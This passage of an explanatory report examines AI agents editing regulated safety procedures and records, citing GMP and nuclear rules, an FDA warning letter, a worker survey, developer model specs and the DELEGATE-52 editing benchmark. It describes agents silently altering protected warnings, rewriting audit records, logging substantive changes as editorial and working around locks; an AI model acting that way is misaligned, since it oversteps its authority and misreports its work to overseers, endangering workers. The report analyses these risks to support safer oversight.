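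Nuclear plants add a screening step under section 50.59. The licence holder first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which requires a licence amendment. It then checks whether the change could adversely affect a safety-related function that the plant's safety analysis relies on, or how operators perform or control that function. If so, the licence holder evaluates the change more fully against eight criteria, such as whether it would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction. If the change meets any of these criteria, the licence holder needs the NRC's approval before making it.

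The screener normally works from somebody's description of the change. If the description reads "isolator number added", the screener has no reason to think about test intervals. Even a careful screening can then miss an altered interval, and its record goes on file as evidence that the change was safe.

### Completed records and the audit trail

Drug regulators distinguish instructions, which tell people what to do, from records, which show what they did. An AI agent can help improve an instruction, but it should not rewrite a completed record, because the record is evidence, including its mistakes. An agent asked to tidy a folder that contains both may not tell them apart.

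The European Commission's *Chapter 4* (2011), the documentation chapter of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), requires anyone who alters an entry to sign and date the alteration and leave the original readable. If a technician writes 8.5 bar, crosses it out and writes 8.2, an investigator can see that somebody had doubts about the reading. An agent that replaces this entry with a clean table showing only 8.2 removes that information, even if 8.2 is correct.

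Part 11 applies the same principle to electronic records in the United States. The system must record when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure what was there before. Since 2003 the FDA has said it will not generally enforce some of Part 11's detailed requirements, including those on audit trails, though companies must still follow the underlying record-keeping rules.

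An audit trail would help an investigator reconstruct what happened to the test requirement, because it would show the old text, the new text and the time of the change. If the agent worked through the engineer's account, however, the trail might list the engineer as the author of a change the engineer never saw. A corrected comma and a weakened requirement are also recorded with the same kind of entry, so somebody still has to read the trail.

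Electronic signatures leave a related gap. Part 11 requires a signature to stay linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record. But if an agent cleans up the formatting after a manager signs, the version on the shop floor is not the one the manager approved. The company then needs a new approval or proof that the words are identical.

### Europe's unfinished rules on AI in drug manufacture

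Chapter 4 long predates the use of language models to edit procedures, but several of its requirements fit that use closely. Authorised people must approve, sign and date documents that contain instructions. Operating procedures should use an "imperative mandatory style", which is a reason not to change "Close the valve" to "The valve should be closed". Copying a working document from its master must not introduce errors. This requirement is hard to meet when a model regenerates the text, because the small risk of a copying error in each passage adds up over a long procedure.

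The EU is revising Chapter 4 together with Annex 11, on computerised systems, and has drafted a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The draft chapter comes from a joint project with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. PIC/S's *Chapter 4* makes the company accountable for the integrity of documents "produced or processed" with AI. "Processed" covers edits to existing documents as well as new drafts.

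Under the draft, companies should also judge the risk to their data by how easily somebody could alter it and how likely they are to catch the change in a routine review. An unrequested one-word change to a long procedure is easy to make and likely to be missed.

Draft Annex 22 is stricter about the technology itself. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes its main terms in a Pharmaceutical Online column of 4 November 2026, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use generative AI in other work if qualified people are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose.

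It is unclear which side of that line an editing agent falls on. The agent does not run the process or release a batch, so a company could call its work clerical. But if it changes a temperature in a production instruction, it affects the product about as directly as a faulty controller would. It is safer to classify the agent by the importance of the document it edits.

If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, the draft treats that person as part of the controlled process. The company would have to write down the person's responsibility, monitor how consistently they perform, and keep records. Depending on the risk, it might have to review every output. Bhandari thinks this is the harder part, because companies have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

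One of Bhandari's clients used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and the quality team approved each rating. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. Familiar words such as "sterile" were missing there, so the tool rated every problem medium or low. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, and the team noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results.

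An editing agent could cause the same problem in a company's procedures. If it softened one obligation word in each of 300 documents, 300 reviewers might each decide that the change was too small to dispute.

None of the new European texts was binding when Bhandari wrote, and the timetable has slipped. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments on Annex 22. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported that by April officials had finished reviewing the comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22 but were still reviewing about 2,900 on Annex 11. *EMA*, GMP Publishing's summary of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) work plan, gives the end of 2026 as the target for all three. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027.

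The restriction on language models may not survive. Many of those consulted objected to a categorical ban and preferred to judge each use by its risk. For a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, EMA asked experts how well guardrails can prevent or detect fabricated data, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards, according to its page *Good manufacturing practice*. The workshop did not change the draft. Scilife, a supplier of quality-management software, notes that the 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a revised one takes effect.

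### The "editorial change" route

Full document control is slow. If correcting "agitater" takes three signatures and a training session, people will leave the misspelling alone, or fix it without telling anyone. Most organisations therefore have a simpler process for editorial changes.

NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities from the engineering society ASME, allows lighter review of "inconsequential editorial corrections". It requires the organisation to specify which types of change qualify and who may make that decision, so that nobody skips a necessary review by accident.

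Some companies list the kinds of changes that count as editorial, such as changes to spelling, punctuation, page numbers and job titles. Others treat any change as editorial if it doesn't alter the meaning or intent. A list is easier to apply and to audit. Replacing "shall" with "should" is plainly not a spelling correction, so under a list it goes to full review. Under the other approach, the outcome depends on whether the person deciding knows what "shall" means in a procedure.

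Lists of permitted minor edits can also allow changes that alter meaning. "Isolate the agitator and the pump, if the hatch is open" appears to make both actions conditional. Without the comma, a reader could take the condition to apply only to the pump. Changing "shift supervisor" to "shift manager" is harmless if the company has renamed the job, but if it employs both, the edit gives one person's authority to another.

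Who decides matters at least as much as the definition. The author knows what the change was meant to do but has an interest in the quicker route, while a document controller is more neutral but may know nothing about the equipment. Many older technical specifications for US reactors allowed a temporary change to a procedure only if it kept the procedure's intent and two members of the plant's management approved it, at least one of whom held a senior operator's licence. They also required a further review within 14 days.

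A company cannot always avoid review by classifying a change as minor. ISO 13485 lets it designate a function other than the original one to approve spelling corrections, but that function must still have access to the relevant background information. A US drug factory can shorten the quality unit's review of minor changes to a production procedure, but the unit must still approve them. Approved drug labels are also subject to separate rules, which have their own category for editorial changes.

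AI rewrites fit badly into the editorial route because people tend to classify a change by what they requested. "Tidy the language" sounds editorial, so the engineer ticks that box before the agent has written anything. The agent then makes the four damaging changes in the original tank example, but they are still listed as editorial on the form.

The lighter review does little to correct the mistake. The controller checks the title, date and revision number. A marked-up copy exists, but the agent has changed nearly every line, and the controller can hardly query them all. The agent's own summary may mention only improved clarity. Because the change is treated as editorial, the company skips the impact assessment, the technical review and probably the training, where someone who knows the tank would have read the text.

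The route has always had this weakness, since human copy-editors can make the same mistakes, but it is more serious with an AI agent that can rewrite 40 procedures in an afternoon. It would be sensible to classify an AI edit only after comparing the original and edited texts, and to let the most serious change decide the route for the whole document. One altered obligation word would then send the document to full review, even if all the other changes were to punctuation.

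### Enforcement against unreviewed AI text

Regulators have so far dealt with a cruder failure, in which a company uses AI to write its documents and nobody checks them. The FDA issued *Warning Letter 320-26-58*, dated 2 April 2026, to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic products. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* describes it as the first FDA warning letter related to AI.

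When FDA inspectors visited Purolea in October 2025, the company told them it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA found that Purolea had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. This violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

The inspectors also found that the company had shipped products without first validating its manufacturing process (showing that it works reliably). Purolea replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the agent's output.

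The Purolea case concerns drafting rather than the silent alteration of approved text, and the company had no sound, approved procedure for an agent to damage. The FDA's letter is also weak evidence of how the agency would treat an otherwise competent manufacturer, because Purolea had much larger problems, including insects in the building and products released without tests for microbes. The letter is a notice of violations to which the company may respond, not a court judgment.

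Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought the FDA objected because nobody had reviewed the AI-drafted documents and nobody at the company knew enough to recognise a wrong answer. Richardson did not think the agency objected to AI drafting itself.

That reading fits the regulation, which the FDA applied to AI without a new rule. It also extends to edits, because section 211.100 covers changes to procedures. But "review the output" is easier to follow for a new document than for an edited one. Reviewers know that every sentence of a new draft needs checking, but when revision 7 comes with a description of the change, they may reasonably read only the part it mentions.

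In September 2026, WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, warned employers about AI-written safety documents. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026), the regulator had seen policies that cited other provinces' laws or American standards. Some left out hazards specific to the workplace or legally required procedures. WorkSafeNB told employers to verify the content, because AI "does not replace your duty to exercise due diligence", but it did not forbid them from using AI.

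The reported advisory gives no figures on how common these errors are. It too is about drafting, though one of the errors could easily arise in an edit. An agent asked to update the references in a New Brunswick procedure might replace a correct provincial citation with OSHA's lockout standard, which is far better known but has no force there.

Workers' accounts suggest that review is inconsistent. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*). Of the 399 respondents who could see how their workplace produces safety documents, 51% said it uses generative AI to help write them. Only 49% said anyone independently reviews the AI's text before use.

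Company leaders were far more likely to report independent review (74%) than frontline workers (36%) or safety professionals (23%). Herbert Post, TRADESAFE's vice president, suggested that some reviews may happen out of workers' sight. This would explain the safety professionals' answers less well, because they would often be the ones doing the review.

More than a third of respondents said they had seen AI-written safety documents that skipped a hazard step, gave vague instructions or relied on out-of-date requirements. A fifth reported a bad outcome that they linked to such a mistake, most often a near miss. These are recollections, collected by a company with a commercial interest in workplace safety, and nobody appears to have checked the incidents. They are a reason to investigate, but are less useful for estimating how often harm occurs.

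The survey also tested whom workers blame. Respondents read about a faulty safety procedure that led to a serious injury, with the author and the review varied at random:

| How the company produced the procedure | Blamed leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 49% |
| AI drafted it and somebody reviewed it | 39% |
| AI drafted it and nobody reviewed it | 56% |

When the AI draft was unreviewed, only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. If TRADESAFE divided the sample evenly, about 171 people saw each version, and a gap of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 17-point gap between the reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is therefore probably not due to chance, but the seven-point gap between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure could easily be. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that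 workers blame their leaders more for using AI than for a person's mistake.

Legal responsibility in these industries usually stays with the employer or manufacturer, regardless of whom survey respondents blame. Responsibility within the company is often less clear, since only 18% of respondents knew of a formal policy on who answers for an error in AI-assisted safety text. Post wants a named person to sign each lockout procedure and answer for it. Document control records a name at approval, but if the edit was treated as editorial, that person may be a controller who checked only the revision number.

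## When no law fixes the words: arguments for and against editing them

A company that names a person responsible for each procedure still has to decide what an editing agent may do before that person reviews the text. The law settles this for the tank's hazard label but not for the lockout warning.

Four main arguments support leaving such text alone by default. The agent may lack the authority to change it, something else may depend on the exact words, the document may not explain why they were chosen, and the harm from a mistake may far outweigh the benefit of a smoother sentence. The strength of each argument depends on the circumstances.

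### Who may change the sentence

The supervisor who asked for tidier language can edit the file but may not have the authority to rewrite the lockout warning. If the safety manager has to approve changes to the warning, the supervisor can't authorize an AI agent to make them without that approval. The same limit would apply to a temporary typist given the same file and request.

People often make small corrections without formal authority, and nobody minds if a typist fixes "agitater". Lack of authority is a weak argument against correcting spelling but a strong one against changing what technicians must do. The argument no longer applies if the safety manager requests the edit and names the warning. In a workshop with two employees, the person asking is often the person responsible anyway.

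Authority also doesn't guarantee quality, since a manager can approve a dangerous change and an agent can make a good one without permission. Approval is useful mainly because it involves someone who knows the tank and is accountable for the wording.

### What depends on the exact words

Suppose the factory's tablets show every paragraph that begins with "WARNING:" in red before a job starts. The agent's version of the lockout warning dropped that word, so the tablets would not have shown the warning even if the agent had kept everything else.

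Software engineers know this problem as Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it observably does, whatever its makers promised. People come to depend on a document's wording in the same way. A training slide may quote the warning, and a translator may have matched each Polish sentence to an English one. If an agent writes "disconnect switch" in one place to avoid repeating "isolator", a technician may look for a second device.

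An agent can partly check this by searching the company's other files for the phrase. If it finds nothing, the argument is weaker, but a file search would miss a painted sign or a sentence that technicians have memorized.

Treating the argument as a ban on editing would also make every badly designed dependency on exact wording permanent. Software that hides a warning because one word is missing needs fixing, but the word has to stay until then.

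### Reasons missing from the page

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence because it seems useless. Chesterton advised forbidding this until the reformer could explain why somebody had put the fence there.

Suppose the tank procedure also includes the instruction "Wait four minutes after the agitator stops before opening the hatch." The engineer who added the wait wanted to let vapour clear, but that explanation is in an incident file the agent has never seen. The agent could easily cut the wait as unnecessary, since the agitator has already stopped.

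A capable model can infer many reasons without being told them. It can probably explain why a stop button doesn't isolate a motor, because that is standard lockout advice, but it is much less likely to have information about the vapour in one particular tank. The argument is therefore strongest for local details such as waiting times and odd exceptions, which also tend to look the most arbitrary to an outsider.

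Many odd sentences have no good reason behind them. Somebody may have copied them from another factory's template. If agents preserve every sentence that might have a purpose, procedures will keep growing, because each accident adds a sentence and nobody dares to remove one.

Chesterton's rule allows people to remove a fence once they know what it was for. An agent that doubts a sentence can ask what it is for, and the company can record the answer beside the text, much as a nuclear plant keeps the reasons for its technical specifications.

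### When a small risk outweighs the benefit

The argument from cost is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose that smoothing one sentence is worth $20 in readers' time. There is a 1% chance that the edit changes the meaning, and reviewers miss half of such changes. A missed change does $100,000 of harm on average. The expected loss is

0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500.

The edit costs 25 times what it is worth. The $100,000 is an average over all missed changes, most of which would never hurt anybody. For example, the average would be $100,000 if one in 100 missed changes led to a $10 million accident and the rest cost nothing.

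Better review changes the answer, but it has to be much better:

| Share of changed meanings that reviewers miss | Expected loss | Gain or loss from the edit, before the cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | −$480 |
| 10% | $100 | −$80 |
| 2% | $20 | $0 |
| 1% | $10 | +$10 |

The edit breaks even only when reviewers catch 98% of changed meanings. If each reviewer independently misses half of them, it would take six reviewers to exceed 98%. Reviewers who all rely on the same incomplete summary will tend to miss the same change, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their misses were independent.

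Review also costs money. Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour comes to $10, which cancels the gain in the last row. Making fewer mistakes would also improve the result. If reviewers still miss half of them, the edit breaks even at a 0.04% chance of changing the meaning, or one in 2,500.

These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. For a canteen notice, where a changed meaning might do $1,000 of harm, the expected loss is $5, and the edit is worth making even with careless review.

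The same calculation favours rewriting a warning that is confusing. The $20 benefit, which was too small to justify an edit, was for making an already clear sentence smoother. If technicians often misread the lockout warning, a clearer version might prevent accidents with an expected cost of $2,000. Even if reviewers missed half of any mistakes in the rewrite, it would then be worth $1,500 after subtracting the expected loss.

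A single total of benefits and risks also doesn't show who gains and who loses from an edit. The supervisor gets a tidier file, while the technician who enters the tank bears most of the risk.

### Text that ought to change

Preserving text can be dangerous, because a warning may name an isolator that the factory removed last year or be so long that nobody finishes reading it. Labeling the warning as protected can make it look more reliable than it is. An editing agent may be the first in years to read every line of the procedure, so telling it to leave the words alone could waste the best chance of finding such errors.

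This is a good reason for agents to read protected text critically and propose changes, but a much weaker reason to let them apply those changes. Suppose an agent notices that the warning names the wrong isolator and quietly corrects the error. The file is now right, but the sign on the wall may still be wrong, and nobody learns that technicians may have been locking the wrong switch for months. If the agent proposes the correction instead, it alerts someone who can stop the work and warn people.

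Proposing an edit instead of making it causes delay, and the faulty text may stay in force while the safety manager is on holiday. If the error is urgent, the agent should describe the danger at the top of its reply. The supervisor can then stop people from using the procedure, which is faster and safer than waiting for a new revision.

Another objection is that an agent may under-edit, leaving text unchanged that it must change to fulfill the request. If the factory raises the tank's test pressure, the new figure may belong in the test requirement, an appendix and the label on the gauge. An agent that changes only the sentence it was shown leaves the procedure with conflicting figures, which can be worse than leaving the old figure everywhere. Most people who ask for an update expect the agent to make it everywhere it applies.

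The agent should therefore search widely for passages that depend on the pressure, but limit the changes it applies. It can send the whole set of passages to the responsible person for approval. If changing only some of them would create a contradiction, it should change none until that person has decided.

### Flags that nobody reads

If an agent raises 60 queries about every document, people will soon start clicking "accept" without reading them. The company is then arguably worse off than with no queries, because it has a record that somebody considered each change when nobody did.

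Hospitals have long had this problem with drug safety alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but people who see many irrelevant alerts also learn to stop reading them. In the invented calculation, if a reviewer misses 2% of changed meanings on a quiet day but 50% when there are too many queries, the expected loss rises from $20 back to $500.

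Part of the remedy is to flag less. An agent doesn't need to report every protected sentence it left unchanged, and it can raise a repeated problem just once. It can put spelling corrections in a single list, separate from anything that might change the meaning.

Proposing a change also keeps the approved words in force if nobody responds, whereas a change the agent has already applied would stay in place. This protects good text from bad edits, but it also leaves existing errors uncorrected until somebody reviews the proposals, so a company still needs a person to do that.

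### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. The rules below cover the scope of tasks in general, and none is specific to safety text.

OpenAI issued its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One such situation is when somebody wants a file tidied and it contains an unmarked warning.

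*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new edition with the previous one. OpenAI wants its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and to ask when the meaning is unclear. They may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but they should not treat a prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. This resembles the distinction between proposing a change and applying it.

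OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though an AI model consulted on it answered that it made no practical difference. In the factory, a supervisor who tells the agent not to list its changes could presumably stop the report that the safety manager needs.

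The larger gap is that OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions take priority leaves out people outside the conversation, such as a safety manager who wrote the warning but isn't using the agent. The ranking puts OpenAI first, then developers, who build applications on its models, then users.

OpenAI (2025), an earlier edition from October 2025, gave instructions inside quoted text and tool output no authority by default, and Mowshowitz found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged in the current edition. A line above the warning that reads "Do not change without the safety manager's approval" would not bind the model by itself.

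The model should probably respect the line anyway. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Model Spec explains how models should use context to understand what people intend. A developer can remove the doubt by putting the same rule in the application's instructions, which outrank the supervisor's request.

Some of OpenAI's earlier guidance, from 2025, was closer to ordinary editing. It told models transforming a text not to change aspects the user hadn't asked them to change. But a request to "tidy the language" covers all the wording, so even this rule would do little to protect the lockout warning.

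Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that a person who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes, so Claude would be interpreting the request too liberally if it altered the essay's substance. In a programming example, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to be honest about what it did.

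In the tank example, these rules favour leaving the lock in the warning and reporting any concern about it. They don't explain how to recognise substance when it depends on one word of obligation, such as "shall" or "should". The essay example is also simpler than the factory's case, because an essay's writer can normally approve any change to it, but the supervisor can't do that for the warning.

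Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is for the company's in-house models, on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a rule that models must fail a task rather than work around their restrictions. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

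If the factory's software locks the warning, a model that follows this rule should return an unfinished edit rather than delete the file and create a new one without the lock. The rule helps much less if nobody has marked the warning as protected, because there is no restriction to work around. It also leaves open whether the model should abandon the whole job or only the part it isn't allowed to do. For a long procedure with one locked paragraph, finishing the rest is usually more useful.

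All three documents describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write such documents. A factory that wants its warnings left unchanged should therefore write its own rule for the agent.

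### A decision sequence for the mixing tank

The arguments and objections suggest four possible responses, which an agent can consider in order for each passage:

1. **Edit** if the request covers the passage and the text is not protected, or if the person responsible has approved the exact change. List the change in the reply.
2. **Propose** if the text is protected and the agent can write a better version. Leave the stored words in place, and give the responsible person the old wording, the new wording and the reason.
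3. **Leave and flag** if something looks wrong but the agent can't tell what the right words are. If nothing looks wrong, leave the passage without comment.
4. **Refuse** if somebody insists on applying an unapproved change to protected text, or asks the agent to hide one. Finish the rest of the job.

When the agent is unsure whether a passage is protected, and a wrong version could injure somebody, it should treat the passage as protected. If the passage is not protected, the agent will have proposed an edit that it could have made directly.

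Suppose that the tank procedure opens with a wordy introduction, and that an appendix gives the test pressure as 9 bar instead of 8.5. The supervisor's request to "tidy the language" would then lead to these decisions:

| Passage | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Edit | The agent shortens it and lists the change. |
| Lockout warning | Propose | The old words stay while the safety manager considers a shorter version. |
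| Test requirement | Leave and flag | Both pressures stay, and the agent asks the engineer which is right. |
| Hazard label | Leave | The prescribed wording stays. |
| Controller comment | Leave | The extract still matches the program on the controller. |

For the warning, the agent might suggest "WARNING: Before opening the hatch, lock the agitator's isolator in the off position. The stop button does not isolate the motor." This is seven words shorter and keeps every safeguard. The safety manager may still prefer to list switching off and locking as separate actions. Review takes ten minutes in this invented example, and the manager could reasonably decide that cutting seven words doesn't justify it.

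Suppose the supervisor replies that locking the isolator wastes 20 minutes a shift, and tells the agent to delete that step and record the change as editorial. The agent should refuse to do either. It can offer to send the complaint about lost time to the safety manager, who may know a quicker way to lock the isolator. The manager's approval would not be enough to remove the step, because OSHA's standard requires the procedure to explain how to secure the machine.

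## Experiments on editing whole documents

The cost calculation for the lockout warning used an invented figure, a 1% chance that an edit changes the meaning. Experiments on whole documents give a better idea of the real risk. The largest uses DELEGATE-52, a benchmark Laban, Schnabel and Neville released in April 2026. It simulates a person who gives a language model a series of jobs on a document without checking the results in between.

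### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage

Researchers normally score an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but writing correct versions for thousands of edits would take far too long. Laban and colleagues instead paired each edit with a second one that reverses it. A perfect editor would return the original document after both edits, so any difference in content is damage.

A test run works like this:

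1. The researchers collected real documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. They built 310 work environments, each with a starting document, a set of paired edits (usually five to ten) and some related files that the edits don't need.
2. The model receives the files and a forward instruction. Nothing in the instruction mentions that a reversal will follow.
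3. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives its own edited version and the reverse instruction.
4. A program written for that field extracts the contents of the result and compares them with the original. It gives a score from 0 to 100 and tolerates differences in layout that don't affect the content.
5. The model carries on from its reconstructed document, including any damage, with another pair of edits. The run ends after ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

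In symbols, let *s*₀ be the original document and *M* the model. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the forward and reverse instructions in round trip *i*, the document after that trip is

*s*ᵢ = *M*(*M*(*s*ᵢ₋₁; *a*ᵢ); *b*ᵢ),

and its score is 100 × sim(*s*₀, *s*ᵢ), where sim is the field's own measure of similarity, from 0 to 1. The comparison is always with the original, so damage from an early trip keeps lowering the score unless a later edit happens to repair it.

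In an invented example, the forward instruction is to split a ledger of 40 expenses into one file per spending category and to record the original order in a separate file. The reverse instruction is to merge the files back into one ledger in that order. While splitting the ledger, the model drops a payment for gloves and changes the cost of a pump repair from $1,250 to $1,520. It then merges the files without error. If the scoring program marks each entry right or wrong and weights all entries equally, the ledger scores 38 out of 40, or 95%. The actual programs are more elaborate, but in either case nobody could tell from a score of 95% whether the mistakes matter.

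A model could score 100 by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, Laban and colleagues used another language model to classify 12,409 editing steps. The tested models attempted at least part of the task in about 94% of the steps. In about 17%, they attempted only part of it. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models edit.

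### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The three leading models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, had damaged about 25% of the content on average by the end of the runs. The scores below are for the best model and four from OpenAI.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
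| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 |

GPT 5.4 was about five points ahead of GPT 4.1 after one round trip and 22 points ahead after ten. A company that compares agents on a single edit could therefore greatly underestimate the gap between them after a year of updates to the same file.

The models improved quickly. GPT-4o, in a version from November 2024, finished at 14.7, so OpenAI's score rose by 57 points in 16 months.

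In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7 after 100 interactions. It lost about 27 points in the first 20 interactions and 14 in the next 80. The decline could have slowed partly because the researchers reused the same edits. When they repeated a single pair of edits for a whole run, GPT 5.4 kept 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the edits varied. Procedures in a working factory are more like the varied case, because equipment and staff change.

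Average results also differed widely between kinds of document. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from May 2026, reports that Python programs lost less than 1% on average. In separate single round trips with GPT 5.2, scientific and engineering files scored 97.3 on average and everyday documents 89.9. Damage was slightly greater in documents with a lot of ordinary prose and slightly less in those with repeated structures.

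This can be consistent with the finding that leading models miscopy long runs of identical characters. Rows of a table share a layout but hold different values, which probably makes it easier for a model to keep its place in a table than in 300 copies of one character.

The mixing tank's lockout warning is the sort of prose that models damaged more, while the controller extract looks more like the Python files. But the Python result is weak evidence about the extract's comments, because the researchers aimed to keep comments to about a tenth of each document or less and sometimes removed them while preparing the files. A model could score very well on such files and still damage an interlock comment, such as the tank's note that someone may be inside.

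Models did much worse on images than on text. In a small test with six photographs and nine image models, no model scored above 65 after two interactions, and the best final score was about 30. The test didn't include wiring diagrams or hazard symbols, but the result is a good reason not to let an agent redraw them just to change a caption.

### Longer documents and unneeded files

The researchers also cut documents from five fields to different lengths and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at each length:

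| Document length | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

In the table, the share of the document that GPT 5.4 damaged rose from about 9% at 1,000 tokens to 40% at 10,000. The greater number of tokens doesn't by itself explain this rise. If every token had the same fixed chance of damage, the longer document would contain about ten times as many errors, but the damaged share would be the same. GPT 5.4 therefore did worse on each part of a document when the whole was longer, much as models copying lists of numbers made more errors per number in longer lists.

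Splitting a long procedure into sections before editing it might therefore help, though the experiment didn't test this. But splitting would hide links between sections, so somebody would have to check those separately.

Unneeded files, which normally made up 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of each environment, also lowered scores. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score after one round trip by only 0.4 points, but raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. GPT 5.2's final score rose by about eight points.

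An agent that has to search the factory's other files for a test pressure could do so as a separate job, then give the editing model only the passages it needs.

### A few large failures cause most of the loss

The drop to a final score of 71.5 was much closer to many clean round trips and a few with large losses than to a steady loss of about three points per trip. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if the score fell by at least ten points. These failures caused about 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of the loss for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

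If copying errors were independent, large falls would account for much less of the total loss. If each of the 40 entries in the invented ledger independently had a 3% chance of damage in a round trip, which is close to GPT 5.4's average loss, only about 3% of trips would damage four or more entries, enough for a ten-point fall. Those trips would cause about 11% of the total loss, compared with 81% in the experiment.

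The average therefore describes a typical document poorly. About 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one critical failure in 20 interactions, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT 5.4.

Clustering also makes a successful pilot on ten procedures weak evidence that the next hundred will be safe. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of first round trips. A factory that tried it on ten similar documents would see no such failure about 22% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 6.5%, so the same trial would show no critical failure about half the time.

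Tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting items into categories, tended to score lower than local changes to text. The difference was small, and the researchers measured it with only one model. Still, it makes sense to treat "put these procedures into the new template" as a riskier request than "update the phone number", even though both sound clerical.

Large failures are easier to notice than small ones if somebody compares the versions. In safety text, the remaining fifth of the loss may deserve as much attention as the large failures. Changing "shall" to "should" in the tank's test requirement would not lower the score by ten points, and a scoring program that looks mainly at pressures and dates might not detect the change.

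### From missing text to wrong text

Stronger models also make different mistakes. Laban and colleagues separated deletion, where content disappears, from corruption, where content is present but wrong. For each document they compared the number of items, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after a round trip:

- coverage = the smaller of 1 and (items afterwards ÷ items originally)
- deletion = 1 − coverage
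- corruption = coverage − similarity score

In the invented ledger, 39 of 40 entries remain, so coverage is 0.975 and deletion is 0.025. The similarity score is 0.95, so the total loss is 0.05 and the other 0.025 is corruption. The missing gloves entry and the altered pump repair entry each account for half of the loss.

The researchers could apply this method in 38 of the 52 fields. Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count probably misses some deletions, because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the total unchanged. In a second analysis, which labelled individual failures, deletion made up 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 43% for weaker models. This difference was smaller but in the same direction.

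This shift makes review harder. If an agent leaves out half of a procedure, even a manager who knows nothing about the tank can notice the missing pages. To catch one wrong isolator number in a complete procedure, the manager has to know the right number or compare the file with the old version. Better models can therefore make fewer mistakes while a quick look misses a larger share of them.

### Microsoft's clarification and the limits of the test

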